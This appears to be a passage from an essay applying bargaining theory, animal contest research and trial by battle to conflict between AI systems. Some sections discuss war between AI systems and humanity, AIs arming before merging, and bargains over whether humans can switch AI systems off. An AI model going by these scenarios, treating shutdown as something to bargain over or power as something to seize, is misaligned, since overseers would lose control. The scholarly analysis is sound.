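Fearon's result requires three assumptions. First, there must be a true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side can prefer to gamble, so each must like getting half for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. If the sides dislike risk, the range is wider, and it would exist even if fighting used no resources and did no damage. Third, the thing in dispute must be divisible. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which could not easily be shared.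 Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible by nature, because parties can usually add side payments or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war.

The parties could settle anywhere in the bargaining range. In Fearon's simplest model, one side takes what it wants, and the other must then accept the result or fight. The side that moves first captures the whole surplus, so A would end up with 55 if it moved first and 25 if B did.

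The 40–60 split also depends on the assumption that failed talks lead to a fight. Suppose instead that both sides would keep their current holdings until one of them chose to attack. The outside option principle then applies, as it did when Aruna had another buyer. B would get 35 from a split based on holdings, but it can expect 45 from attacking, so A has to offer 45 and has no reason to offer more. The split is then 55–45. Two analysts who agree about the odds and costs of a fight could therefore recommend splits 15 units apart.

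### How costs move the split

With an equal division of the surplus, A's share is the middle of the bargaining range:

A's share = 100p + (cB − cA)/2.

Only the difference between the costs matters. The table keeps A's chance of winning at 40%.

| A's cost | B's cost | Fallback for A and B | Range for A's share | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 25, 45 | 25 to 55 | 40–60 |
| 30 | 30 | 10, 30 | 10 to 70 | 40–60 |
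| 35 | 15 | 5, 45 | 5 to 55 | 30–70 |
| 15 | 35 | 25, 25 | 25 to 75 | 50–50 |

Doubling both costs doubles the width of the range but does not change the split. Raising only A's cost by 20 moves 10 units from A to B.

The result also depends on who bears the damage. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a version of the model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, so only the winner bears the loss. If a fight destroyed 30% of the 100 units, A could expect 0.4 × 70 = 28 and B 0.6 × 70 = 42. The total is 70, as before, but the split becomes 43–57. More destruction now helps the weaker side, because the side more likely to win expects to bear more of the loss. If a fight would destroy everything, the split is 50–50 whatever each side's odds of winning.

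### The values handshake

Very capable agents might predict the outcome of a war well enough to make fighting it pointless. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes an illustration by the writer Scott Alexander, in which an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants to fill it with thumbtacks. If they fought, either could lose everything, both would divert resources to weapons, the winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might do something desperate and extremely destructive. If both AIs know and agree that the paperclip maker would have a 60% chance of winning, they can skip the war and divide the universe 60–40.

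The two AIs could also replace themselves with a single successor that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander thinks this is better than splitting the territory. The successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, with no need for trade, and it can present a united front to outsiders.

Dividing by the odds of victory gives A a share of 100p, which lies inside the bargaining range whenever both costs are positive, because it is above 100p − cA and below 100p + cB. Parties that agree on the odds can therefore find a deal that both prefer to fighting, even if they know nothing about each other's costs. When the costs are equal, this deal also splits the surplus equally.

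The main objection is that an agreement on these terms rewards whoever is most dangerous. Each percentage point that B adds to its chance of winning is worth one unit. If B can gain 10 points by spending 8 units on weapons, it should do so, and so should A. Their efforts then cancel out, so the division stays the same and together they have lost 16 units. If the parties split the surplus equally instead, B can also gain from a weapon that only makes the war worse for A, as the third row of the table shows.

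Alexander counts military build-up among the costs that a merger avoids. A merger can avoid any build-up after the two AIs meet, but an AI that expects to merge on these terms has a reason to arm beforehand. The AIs could predict this arms race too and divide resources as if it had already happened, but they would then have to agree on how both the arms race and the war would have gone.

Conflict also does badly on the extortion test in our example. If neither side could attack and they bargained from current holdings, B would get 35. With a fight as the fallback, B gets 60. Part of the increase makes up for the 10 units that A took, but B still gets 15 more than the 45 it would have got from the original holdings. B's threat to attack is credible without any special ability to commit, because B can expect 45 from fighting and has only 20 now.

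### Private information and the motive to misstate it

Under Fearon's assumptions, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war, so war between rational parties needs an explanation. Fearon's two main explanations are that each side may have private information about its strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate, and that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal both would like.

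Overconfidence can make the bargaining range seem to disappear. In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 peacefully or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each puts its chance of winning at 50%, fighting is worth $30 to each, and many divisions would give both more. If each is sure it would win, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Smaller errors are enough in our example. If A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its chance at 75%, A wants at least 45 and B at least 60, which adds up to 105.

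But the game theorist John Harsanyi argued that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If so, the two sides can disagree about the odds only when one knows something the other doesn't. Fearon asks why they don't then pool what they know, which would let them agree on the odds and settle.

A party cannot credibly show its strength just by asserting it. If A offered more to any B that reported being strong, every B would report being strong, so A would learn nothing from the report and would have no reason to change its offer. In July 1914, for example, Germany's foreign secretary discounted Russian warnings before most of them had arrived, writing that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believable, a signal must involve a loss or risk that a weaker party would be unwilling to accept. States send such signals by mobilising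 troops or staking their reputation in public, and these actions can themselves make war more likely.

A strong party may also be unable to reveal its strength without losing some of it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its army had improved over the previous decade. Russia made no real concessions because it expected Japan to back down. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct this mistake. Russia would have had no reason to believe a general boast, and a detailed account of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop the plan.

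War can also happen when both sides agree on the odds, if one doesn't know how much fighting would harm the other. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, all of which would go to the winner of a war. A knows that it has a 40% chance of winning and that war would do it 15 units of harm, so it expects to get 25 from fighting. It thinks there is a 60% chance that war would do B 25 units of harm and a 40% chance that it would do B only 5. If A claims 45 units, B will accept in either case. If A claims 65, B will accept only if war would do it 25 units of harm, and will otherwise fight. The larger claim is worth 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 25 = 49 on average, so A does better by claiming 65 and accepting a 40% risk of war, although war would leave both sides worse off than a deal they could have made.

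This calculation lets A make only one offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, let both sides make offers and counteroffers, and let either go to war at any time. If the dissatisfied side is patient enough, there are equilibria in which it answers a low offer with a counteroffer, the other side accepts, and war never occurs. Their historical example is the Agadir Crisis of 1911, when Germany first demanded all of the French Congo and then settled for considerably less. However patient the parties are, though, their model also has equilibria with a risk of war.

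Leventoğlu and Tarar conclude that private information leads to war only in combination with something else, such as slow communication, a leader who may soon lose power, or tactics that commit the parties to their demands. AI systems could probably exchange thousands of offers in the time it took a diplomat to deliver one, which should reduce the risk from slow communication. But DiGiovanni's agents may commit to their demands before talks begin, and an agent that has done this can't respond to a low offer by reducing its demand.

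### When no settlement satisfies every possible opponent

No bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the losses from war would be too small. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems summarises this result, which Fey and Ramsay published in 2011. In their model, each side privately knows its own strength, which game theorists call its type. Both sides know the losses war would cause, how likely each type is, and the odds of victory for every pair of types. Either side can reject a settlement and fight. A settlement that always keeps the peace therefore has to give each side's strongest type at least as much as that type expects from war, and Fey and Ramsay show that this is possible only if the losses from war are large enough.

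Suppose A and B are dividing a total of 100, and the strongest type of each expects to win a war 70% of the time. Each side loses 15 by fighting, whether or not it wins. Each strongest type then needs at least 70 − 15 = 55 to settle, which adds up to 110, so no peaceful settlement can satisfy both. If each side lost at least 20 by fighting, each would need no more than 50, and an equal split would work.

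Both sides can estimate a 70% chance of winning without either making a mistake, because each figure is an average over the opponents that side might face, many of which are weak. If two strong types meet, the true odds may well be 50–50. Each could then expect only 35 from war and would accept 50 if it could see the other's strength. A settlement can't solve this problem by giving strong types 55 and weak types less, because a weak type could claim to be strong.

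Under these conditions, every procedure leaves some pairs of opponents with a chance of fighting, but the result doesn't imply that war is likely. The conditions would change if opponents could prove their strength or run a simulated conflict that both sides trusted.

According to the Foundation's agenda, even the assumptions behind the result may be hard to satisfy. The sides must already agree on how strength translates into odds of winning and on how likely each type is. If they don't, they have to negotiate over those questions first, and each will prefer the answer that gives it a larger share. They could ask a trusted third party for an estimate, but then they need to agree on which one. The costs of war are likely to be private information as well.

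### Commitment problems and shifting power

Parties that agree on everything about a possible war may still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes all 200 units, but each side loses 15 units by fighting. B has a 60% chance of winning now, so it can expect 0.6 × 200 − 15 = 105 from attacking, and A can expect 65. Any deal that gives B between 105 and 135 over the two years is better for both.

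Suppose A is growing so fast that by next year it would be certain to win. Splitting the surplus next year would then give A everything and B nothing. A can offer B all 100 units this year and promise another 15 next year, but A will have no reason to keep that promise. B therefore attacks, because it expects 105 units from attacking and can count on only 100 from a deal.

Fearon stresses that in this kind of preventive war, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. Better information wouldn't help, since the two sides already agree about the odds of winning now and next year.

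Credible commitment by either side would solve the problem. B would have no reason to attack if A could bind itself to give B the 15 units. If B could bind itself to fight next year unless it got at least 10, A would agree, because it would lose 15 by fighting even if it were certain to win. A could also give up some of the resources that are making it stronger. Fearon interprets "compensation" in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory gave its rivals something in return, as a transfer of this kind. Merging into a single successor would also work, provided both sides could verify the successor's values and neither kept a hidden copy of itself. Alexander's handshake assumes this problem is already solved, because its superintelligences already trust each other.

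A large advantage from striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose A would win 60% of the time if it attacked first, and B would win 80% of the time if B did. A needs at least 45 units to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 65, which adds up to 110, so no division of 100 units can satisfy both. Because only one side can strike first, there are still deals that both would prefer to war, but neither can trust the other to keep them. Fearon doubts that such an advantage has often been enough to cause a war by itself, but it narrows the range of stable deals, which makes every other problem worse.

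Goldstein argues that power shifts are especially likely between AI systems and humanity, because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because parties may be able to adjust their bargains to a gradual change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* also starts from *Rationalist Explanations for War*. It considers states competing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. There too, commitment problems matter more than private information.

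Some bargains would themselves make one side stronger in the next dispute. Goldstein's examples are agreements about whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans can switch them off. A and B would have the same problem if they divided computing hardware, because whoever got more processors would probably have better odds next time. Dividing the processors' output instead would be safer.

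### Can anyone forecast the outcome?

Using conflict as a fallback requires an estimate of p. In the example, an error of 10 percentage points moves 10 units, a third of the surplus, from one side to the other. Avoiding a fight requires less precision than dividing fairly. If A and B accept the same estimate and divide by it, each still gets more than it could expect from a fight as long as the estimate is within 15 points of the truth.

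Attempts to predict the outcomes of wars between states have a poor record. Researchers usually measure a state's power with the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which combines the state's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population (*The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter from an online textbook). Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, which compares two states' scores on this index, and found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how their military disputes ended.

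Carroll and Kenkel then trained a combination of machine-learning models on the same six ingredients to estimate how likely each side is to win a dispute, which is the probability used in the costly lottery. The new score predicted outcomes about ten times better than the capability ratio. This is encouraging because the improvement came entirely from better use of old data. But the capability ratio was only slightly better than guessing, so a score ten times better may still be modest. Neither measure includes factors such as morale or the quality of a war plan, which Japan relied on in 1904. Past disputes may also be an unusually hard test, because the weaker side tends to give way before a dispute starts when everyone can see who would win.

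Forecasting whether talks will break down looks harder still. *The Balance of Power and War* tests whether an imbalance of power makes conflict more likely, using data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. Stronger countries are more likely to start conflicts with weaker ones, but when the analysis ignores who started each conflict, unequal pairs fight less often than equal ones. In both analyses, the predicted effect on the chance of conflict is negligible.

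Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If the parties could see a war coming from information they shared, they could adjust their offers to avoid it, so the wars that do happen come from what they couldn't see.

Goldstein gives several reasons why the strength of an AI system would be harder to judge than that of a state. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. AI systems and humans have never fought a war, and one might take place largely in computer networks, where there is little history to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons may not affect an AI. Developers don't fully understand how their models reach decisions, and models can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations and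 may act far faster than people can follow.

Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty alone doesn't cause disagreement, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way. He still thinks disagreement is likely, because humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, people may refuse to believe that an AI could defeat them, and bluffing is more effective when nobody has a good initial estimate.

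Two AI systems would face only some of these problems. They would have no record of past wars either, benchmarks would be just as hard to interpret, and their developers would also have commercial reasons to keep secrets. But they would run at similar speeds and on similar hardware, and systems that had learned from much the same data might analyse evidence in much the same way.

Such secrecy could leave a developer in Japan's position in 1904, because the evidence that would prove its system's strength might also help a rival catch up. An outside evaluator could examine the evidence and publish only an estimate of that strength, but this would work only if the rival trusted the evaluator.

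## How animals and people settle disputes by measuring strength

A and B would find it easier to settle if each could see how strong the other was. Many animals display before they fight, which partly reveals their strength. Competing red deer stags roar at each other, then may walk side by side, and only then lock antlers. A stag that learns it is weaker can leave at any point.

Biologists were puzzled that animals show such restraint in fights. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) describes male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer that crash antlers but hold back when a rival turns and exposes its side. The usual explanation was that restraint helps the species survive. But a male that used its fangs might win more mates and leave more offspring, so Maynard Smith and Price asked whether restraint could also benefit the individual.

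### The hawk–dove game and the assessor

The best-known model of this problem is the hawk–dove game. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out the simple version in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*. People often credit the game to the 1973 paper, but that paper used a more complicated computer simulation, as Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology*. In the simple version, a hawk fights until it is injured or its rival retreats. A dove only displays, and retreats if its rival attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 40 and a serious injury costs 100. The table shows the average payoff to the animal in each row.

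| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 20 |

Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 40 or losing 100, which averages −30. Two doves each win half the time.

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare, and worse when they are common. The population is therefore stable when 40% of behaviour is hawkish, which is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury. Hawks and doves then both average 12, compared with 20 in a population of only doves, and 16% of contests are between two hawks. If the prize were worth more than the loss from an injury, every animal would fight.

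In the 1973 simulation, the most successful strategy was "retaliator", which displays but fights back if attacked. Retaliators averaged 29 points against each other, while a hawk facing retaliators averaged about −18. This is deterrence, an idea Leimar and McNamara trace to Cold War theories about nuclear powers. But every animal in the simulation was equally strong, so displays could not show who would win.

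The biologist Geoffrey Parker argued in 1974 that displays do reveal which animal is stronger. An assessor plays hawk when it judges itself the stronger and dove when it judges itself the weaker. Suppose the prize is worth 40, losing a fight subtracts 100, the stronger animal wins 80% of fights, and everyone judges correctly. Two assessors never fight, and since each is the stronger half the time, they average 20. A hawk among assessors gets 40 when it is stronger and averages 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 100 = −72 when it is weaker, for an overall average of −16. A dove among assessors averages 10, so neither hawks nor doves can spread.

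Giving the weaker assessor nothing is as close as the animals can get to dividing the surplus equally, though it looks harsh beside the agreements in earlier sections. If the fallback is a fight, the stronger animal can expect 12 from it and the weaker −72. An equal division of the surplus would give the stronger animal 62, which is more than the entire prize. Deer can't make side payments, so the stronger one can get no more than the whole prize.

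Assessment doesn't have to be very accurate. In one of Maynard Smith and Parker's cases, large animals always beat small ones, but each contestant misjudges the difference in size a third of the time. Fighting a rival that looks smaller and giving way to one that looks larger is still stable whenever the harm from an injury is between about a fifth of the prize's value and 18 times its value. Fights break out when both sides think they are larger, or when they think they are equal and the prize is worth the risk.

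The animals' agreement on who has the advantage matters more than how well that advantage predicts who would win a fight. If both can see whose horns are longer, horn length can settle the dispute even if it is a poor predictor. Prior ownership can settle disputes in the same way. Two negotiators might likewise gain more from a crude measure of strength that both accept than from a more accurate one that they dispute.

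Assessing a rival before fighting can have a drawback too. In the model in *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks*, an animal that does this loses part of the food during the assessment if its rival has already started eating.

### Learning who is stronger during a contest

Animals often can't judge a rival's strength by looking, so they have to learn it during the contest. Maynard Smith and Parker imagine two rams butting heads over a prize worth 10. The penalty for losing a round starts at 1 and doubles with each further round lost. The stable strategy is to leave after one loss if the stronger ram wins 95% of rounds, after two if it wins 85 or 90%, and after three if it wins 70 to 80%. If the rams are equally strong, they learn nothing from losing a round, and 72% of them stay until they have lost four.

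In 1983, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed a fuller account called the sequential assessment game. Each exchange of displays or blows gives both contestants a noisy reading of the difference in their strength. They average these readings, so their estimates improve as the contest goes on. A contestant leaves once it is sure enough that it is weaker that another exchange isn't worth the effort and risk of injury. Early on, a bad reading could be a fluke, so a contestant leaves only if the reading is very bad. Later, a modest estimated disadvantage is enough.

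Suppose one animal is stronger by 1 unit, and each exchange gives its rival a reading of the difference with a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the weaker animal's average reading shows it ahead is 31% after one exchange, 16% after four and 2% after sixteen. If the difference were only a quarter of a unit, the chance would still be 31% after sixteen exchanges. A difference a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many exchanges to detect with the same confidence, so evenly matched rivals have the longest contests.

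The model may also explain why many contests have stages. Rivals should start with easy displays that reveal little, and move on to more demanding, more informative ones only if they are still unsure. Leimar and McNamara report that contests between males of a small cichlid fish, *Nannacara anomala*, broadly fit this pattern, as do those of red deer. Some species show no clear stages, though, and theorists haven't settled why.

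### Do animals really compare themselves?

Red deer are the classic case. Clutton-Brock and Albon (1979), in *The Roaring of Red Deer and the Evolution of Honest Advertisement*, note that in many large animals fighting ability changes with body condition during a breeding season, with no obvious change in size. A stag that judged a rival by size alone could badly misjudge its current strength. They therefore expected opponents to judge each other by traits that vary with condition, and concluded that stags appear to do this. Roaring suits the purpose because it is tiring. A challenger also has to roar to get an answer, so both stags spend energy to get the information.

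Roaring doesn't prevent every fight between deer. In *The functions of antlers*, Clutton-Brock (1982) reports that fights between rutting males of the larger species are not rare, and that males commonly suffer injuries. At least in deer, fighting is less limited than Maynard Smith and Price thought when they set out to explain "limited war" between animals.

In some contests that look like comparisons of strength, each animal may just carry on until it reaches its own limit of exhaustion or injury, so the one with less stamina leaves first. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* describes male orb-weaving spiders that stop grappling and stretch out their long front legs, apparently to compare them. But the winner's size had no effect on how long the contests lasted, which suggests that each spider was judging only itself.

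Taylor and Elwood showed that contests can be shorter between more unequal rivals even when each animal tracks only its own limit, as *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* explains. The loser of an unequal contest tends to be weak, so it gives up early whoever it is facing. Researchers had for years taken this pattern as a sign that rivals compare their strength. A better test is to analyze winners and losers separately. Under either theory, stronger losers should last longer. If rivals compare their strength, stronger winners should also make contests shorter.

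On this evidence, animals compare themselves with their rivals less than Parker's theory would suggest. Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, pooled earlier studies and found more support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, tested whether animals compare themselves with their rivals more when fighting is dangerous. They collected 80 correlations between contest length and a contestant's strength, half for winners and half for losers, from 36 species. Rivals used weapons on each other in 22 of those species.

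Massote and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected. In species that used weapons, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength made no consistent difference, which suggests that each animal judged only its own strength. The other species showed no consistent pattern. Five seemed to judge only their own strength, five seemed to compare it with their opponent's, and four fitted neither account. Massote and colleagues suggest that animals evolve burdensome weapons where losing a contest means losing most chances to reproduce, so even a weak animal has to fight on.

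This doesn't rule out comparison before the fighting starts. In some species, rivals appear to compare themselves while displaying at a distance, then track only their own condition once they make contact. *Evidence for mutual assessment in a wild primate*, which reports comparison in wild geladas, focuses on displays without contact because these do too little harm for accumulated damage to explain a retreat. Massote and colleagues also used weapons as a stand-in for the lifetime toll of fighting, which nobody has measured for most species, and results varied widely between samples.

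The distinction matters because a contest of endurance can be very wasteful. Maynard Smith and Price analysed one in which nobody gets hurt and the prize goes to whoever persists longer. With equal rivals, the only stable behaviour is to choose a stopping point at random, planning on average to spend as much as the prize is worth. If the prize is worth 40, each rival ends up spending 20 on average, so together they use up its full value.

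### What keeps a signal of strength reliable

A weak animal would gain by looking strong, but signals of strength can still be trusted. *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, by Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, contrasts the two main explanations. One is that a weak animal could fake the signal, but doing so would harm it more than it helped. The other is that faking is physically impossible because the signal depends directly on the quality it shows.

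When two funnel-web spiders dispute a web, they vibrate it, which reveals the difference in their mass, and the lighter one retreats. A spider can't fake its mass on its own, but experimenters have turned likely losers into winners by gluing small lead weights to their backs. The weights worked because the signal measured only mass, even though they didn't make the spiders better fighters.

Maynard Smith and Parker asked what would happen if some animals grew manes that made them look a size larger. If no rival could detect the bluff, it would spread. The most successful bluffers would still act according to their real size, so they would never pick a fight they were likely to lose. Animals might then evolve the ability to detect the bluff, but those that did would recognise some large-looking rivals as their equals and end up in fights that others avoid. In one version of the model, detecting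 the bluff is an advantage only if the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize. Bluffing can therefore survive even when it is detectable, especially where fights are dangerous.

*Dishonesty and the handicap principle* argues that a signal may need to be honest only on average to be useful. Some animal signals have weaker evidence behind them than their fame suggests. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias*, by Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, gives one example.

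Strength seems easier to signal honestly than determination. A weak stag can't roar like a strong one, but any animal can act determined to win. Early theorists therefore expected displays to reveal nothing about determination. Enquist later argued that faking it is risky, because a rival that is truly determined may attack. Birds that want a resource more tend to use stronger threats, though Leimar and McNamara consider the matter unresolved.

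Maynard Smith and Price suggested that musth in bull elephants is a signal of recklessness that is hard to fake. Bulls periodically enter this state, in which they become aggressive and a dark fluid runs down their faces. Other elephants avoid them, and they may gain status that lasts for a while after musth ends. A driver in the game of Chicken has a similar advantage if their car has no steering wheel.

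### When display gives way to fighting

Contests escalate most easily when the rivals are closely matched, when the prize is very valuable, or when the loser has little future to protect. The sequential assessment game explains why close matches escalate, and the hawk–dove game explains why contests over valuable prizes do. For the third case, suppose that an animal in the earlier example loses 30 if it retreats unhurt, because it will have few other chances to mate. A dove facing a hawk now gets −30, the same as a hawk facing a hawk. If the loss from retreating is any larger, every animal does better by fighting.

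In the extreme case, several honeybee queens emerge at about the same time, and they fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony, even though they are probably related. Male fig wasps fight dangerously over the females in a fig, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) adds the risk of death to the sequential assessment game and finds that the value of the prize relative to the value of the future is an important factor in fatal fighting. Leimar and McNamara think this balance explains dangerous fighting better than the threat of retaliation does. A negotiator that expects to be destroyed if it gives way would be in much the same position as a queen bee, and no amount of evidence that it was weaker would give it a reason to back down.

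Very effective weapons can also make fighting worthwhile. When Maynard Smith and Price raised the chance of serious injury from a single attack from 10% to 90%, the hawk strategy became stable. Retaliation deters only if the victim can still fight back after the first blow, which is a version of the first-strike problem in the previous section.

### Trial by battle

From the Norman Conquest until 1179, English courts settled disputes over who owned land mainly by having the parties' representatives fight. *Trial by Battle* (Leeson, 2011) describes how each side hired a champion, who fought with a short club and a small shield. A champion could surrender by crying "craven", and if both were still standing when the stars came out, the side already holding the land won. Deaths were very rare in these cases.

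In a trial by combat over land, God was officially supposed to favour the rightful owner. Leeson argues that the fight worked as an auction, because better champions cost more and both sides paid for theirs whether they won or lost. In Leeson's model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the land is worth 100 to the claimant and 60 to the holder, the claimant spends about 23 and the holder about 14, and the claimant wins 62.5% of the time.

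In an ordinary auction, the claimant would have to pay 60. Leeson treats that payment as a social cost, because whoever received it would have a reason to encourage false claims. In a battle, the two sides spend 37.5, and the risk that the land goes to the side that values it less adds 15. The total cost is 52.5, which is less than the auction's 60. This argument relies on willingness to pay as a measure of how much each side values the land, but a rich claimant could outspend a poor holder who needed the land more. The courts required some evidence before a claim could go forward, but some bogus claims still got through.

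Trial by battle gave the parties a fairly clear fallback, because both could estimate the odds once they had hired their champions. In the example, the claimant could expect 62.5 from a fight and the holder 22.5. Both would do better than by fighting if the claimant took the land and paid the holder between 22.5 and 37.5.

Most disputes seem to have ended without a fight. The historian M. J. Russell found 598 English cases from 1200 to 1250 that mention trial by battle. The parties formally agreed to fight in 226 of them, and champions actually fought in 123, about 21% of the 598. Leeson's inference that nearly 80% settled is too strong. Some fights didn't happen because a party died or failed to appear, and some records may be missing. At least 82 of the 123 fights were in criminal cases, and all the cases date from after the period that Leeson's theory covers. Russell thought that fuller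 records would put the share between two thirds and three quarters.

Individual settlements show the bargaining more clearly. In one twelfth-century case, Juliana de Shobnall claimed land held by Godfrey de Shobnall. Their champions had already entered the arena when the two agreed that she would get an acre and 20 shillings at once, and the rest of the land when he died. In another case, the champions of a prior and a knight named Edward exchanged many blows and then sat down, each afraid to attack. Edward kept the land in return for 19 shillings a year. Private information affected the terms even during the contest. Edward's champion had gone blind in the fight, and the prior would surely have held out for more if he had known.

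Losers generally had little choice but to accept the result, because a court backed it. After a fight, the king ordered the sheriff to hand over the land. Settlements also had public backing. Godfrey, for example, swore in the county court that he wouldn't cheat Juliana of her inheritance.

### Champions and staged fights without a court

Armies have sometimes used champions for a similar purpose. Leeson distinguishes this from trial by battle and calls it "a diplomatic procedure for reducing war's cost". No court could make the losing army comply, and in the famous stories, many of them partly legendary, the arrangement often fails. In the Bible, Goliath says the Philistines will serve the Israelites if he loses, but when David kills him, the Philistines run and the Israelites chase them. In Livy's history, Alba Longa submits to Rome after its three champions lose, but its leader betrays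 Rome in the next war.

Herodotus tells of a contest that failed to settle a dispute because the two sides disagreed about who had won. Sparta and Argos each sent 300 men to fight over a border territory. By nightfall, only two Argives and one Spartan were left alive. The Argives went home to announce their victory, while the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead. Argos claimed victory because it had more survivors, and Sparta because its man had held the ground. The armies then fought a full battle, with heavy losses on both sides.

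Staged fights in highland New Guinea involved whole groups. The anthropologist Pierre Lemonnier mentions societies in which dozens or even hundreds of men would shoot arrows and throw spears at each other all day. Rappaport (1968), in *Pigs for the ancestors*, described a form of staged fighting among the Tsembaga Maring in which men first shot at each other from behind large shields, usually with few deaths. This stage let each side see how many allies the other could gather, and gave tempers time to cool. If the quarrel continued, they could move on to close combat with axes and spears.

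No authority could make the weaker side accept the result of the first stage. Like a stag that has lost a roaring match, the weaker side had a reason to stop only if it expected to do worse in a real fight. Other groups in New Guinea had no such first stage. Among the Anga, whom Lemonnier studied, war consisted largely of ambushes and treachery, and a display of strength beforehand would have given away the surprise that such attacks depend on.

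## Simulated conflict between AI systems

Staged fights still take time, and some participants are injured or killed. Two AI systems might avoid these losses by simulating a war and accepting the result.

### Drawing a winner instead of fighting

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers two states that both want a territory they can't divide. Fearon had argued that such a dispute might leave no peaceful deal that both sides prefer to war. Powell replies that war also allocates the territory by chance, since each side wins it with some probability, but both suffer losses in the fighting. A lottery with the same probabilities and no fighting is better for both, so indivisibility alone can't explain a war. The obstacle to such a lottery is that the loser may not honour the result.

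Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, built on this with a way to run the lottery. Suppose both sides trust a war simulator in which A wins 40% of the runs. They can run it once and give everything to the winner. In our example, a real war is worth 25 to A and 45 to B on average. The simulated war is worth 40 to A and 60 to B, because each side avoids losing 15 units in the fighting.

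A and B don't have to agree on A's chance of winning, as long as both accept the simulator and neither controls its random numbers. They could also run it many times and divide the units in proportion to the wins, which gives the same 40–60 division as Alexander's handshake. After 10,000 runs, luck would rarely change A's share by more than one unit, but errors in the simulator's assumptions could change it much more.

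### When copying the odds is not enough

Powell compares the lottery with fighting, but A and B could also negotiate. Suppose A still has a 40% chance of winning, but war would reduce A's payoff by 5 and B's by 25.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Real war | 35 | 35 |
| Bargaining with war as the fallback | 50 | 50 |
| Simulator that copies only the odds | 40 | 60 |

Both sides do better with the simulator than with war, but A should refuse the simulator if A expects the talks to succeed. If talks fail with probability q and failure means war, bargaining is worth 50 − 15q to A. This is less than the 40 A gets from the simulator only if q is above two thirds.

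A simulator that replaces the talks therefore has to reproduce each side's bargaining position, including the costs. Here, A should win half of the draws instead of 40%. Such a simulator is harder to build because it needs figures for damage as well as victory. Each side also gains half a unit for every unit by which it understates its own cost.

If the simulator counts the costs of war, it also restores the reward for weapons that only make a war worse for the other side. Those weapons would make no difference if it copied only the odds of winning. Both versions still reward B for becoming more likely to win, so simulated conflict does no better than real conflict on the extortion test.

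### Keeping demands where they were

In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes using the simulator only after talks have failed. Each side makes the demands it would have made anyway. The sides divide the resource as before if their demands are compatible, and honour the result of a simulated war if they clash. The Center presents this as a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies.

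With costs of 5 and 25, this arrangement makes it acceptable to A to use even the simulator that copies only the odds. A still gets 50 if talks succeed. If they fail, A now gets 40 instead of 35, and B gets 60 instead of 35.

Making breakdown less destructive can lead a party to demand more. B used to accept 50 because refusing meant a war worth 35 to it. If refusing now brings 60, B has no reason to accept 50. Unless something holds B to its earlier demand, the talks will always fail and A will end up with 40. A can foresee this, so it may refuse to join.

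The Center's reply is that an agent should get its counterpart's cooperation only if its demands stay as they would have been. It has two candidate definitions:

- Participation independence: B makes the same demand whether or not A agrees to use the simulator.
- Foreknowledge independence: B makes the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that A would not agree.

B could meet the first condition and violate the second. Suppose B demands 60 whatever A does, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known beforehand that A would refuse. If A refuses, the higher demand may start a real war. The same problem could arise years earlier, if B's developers trained it to bargain harder because they expected a simulator to make any failure less harmful. The Center has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

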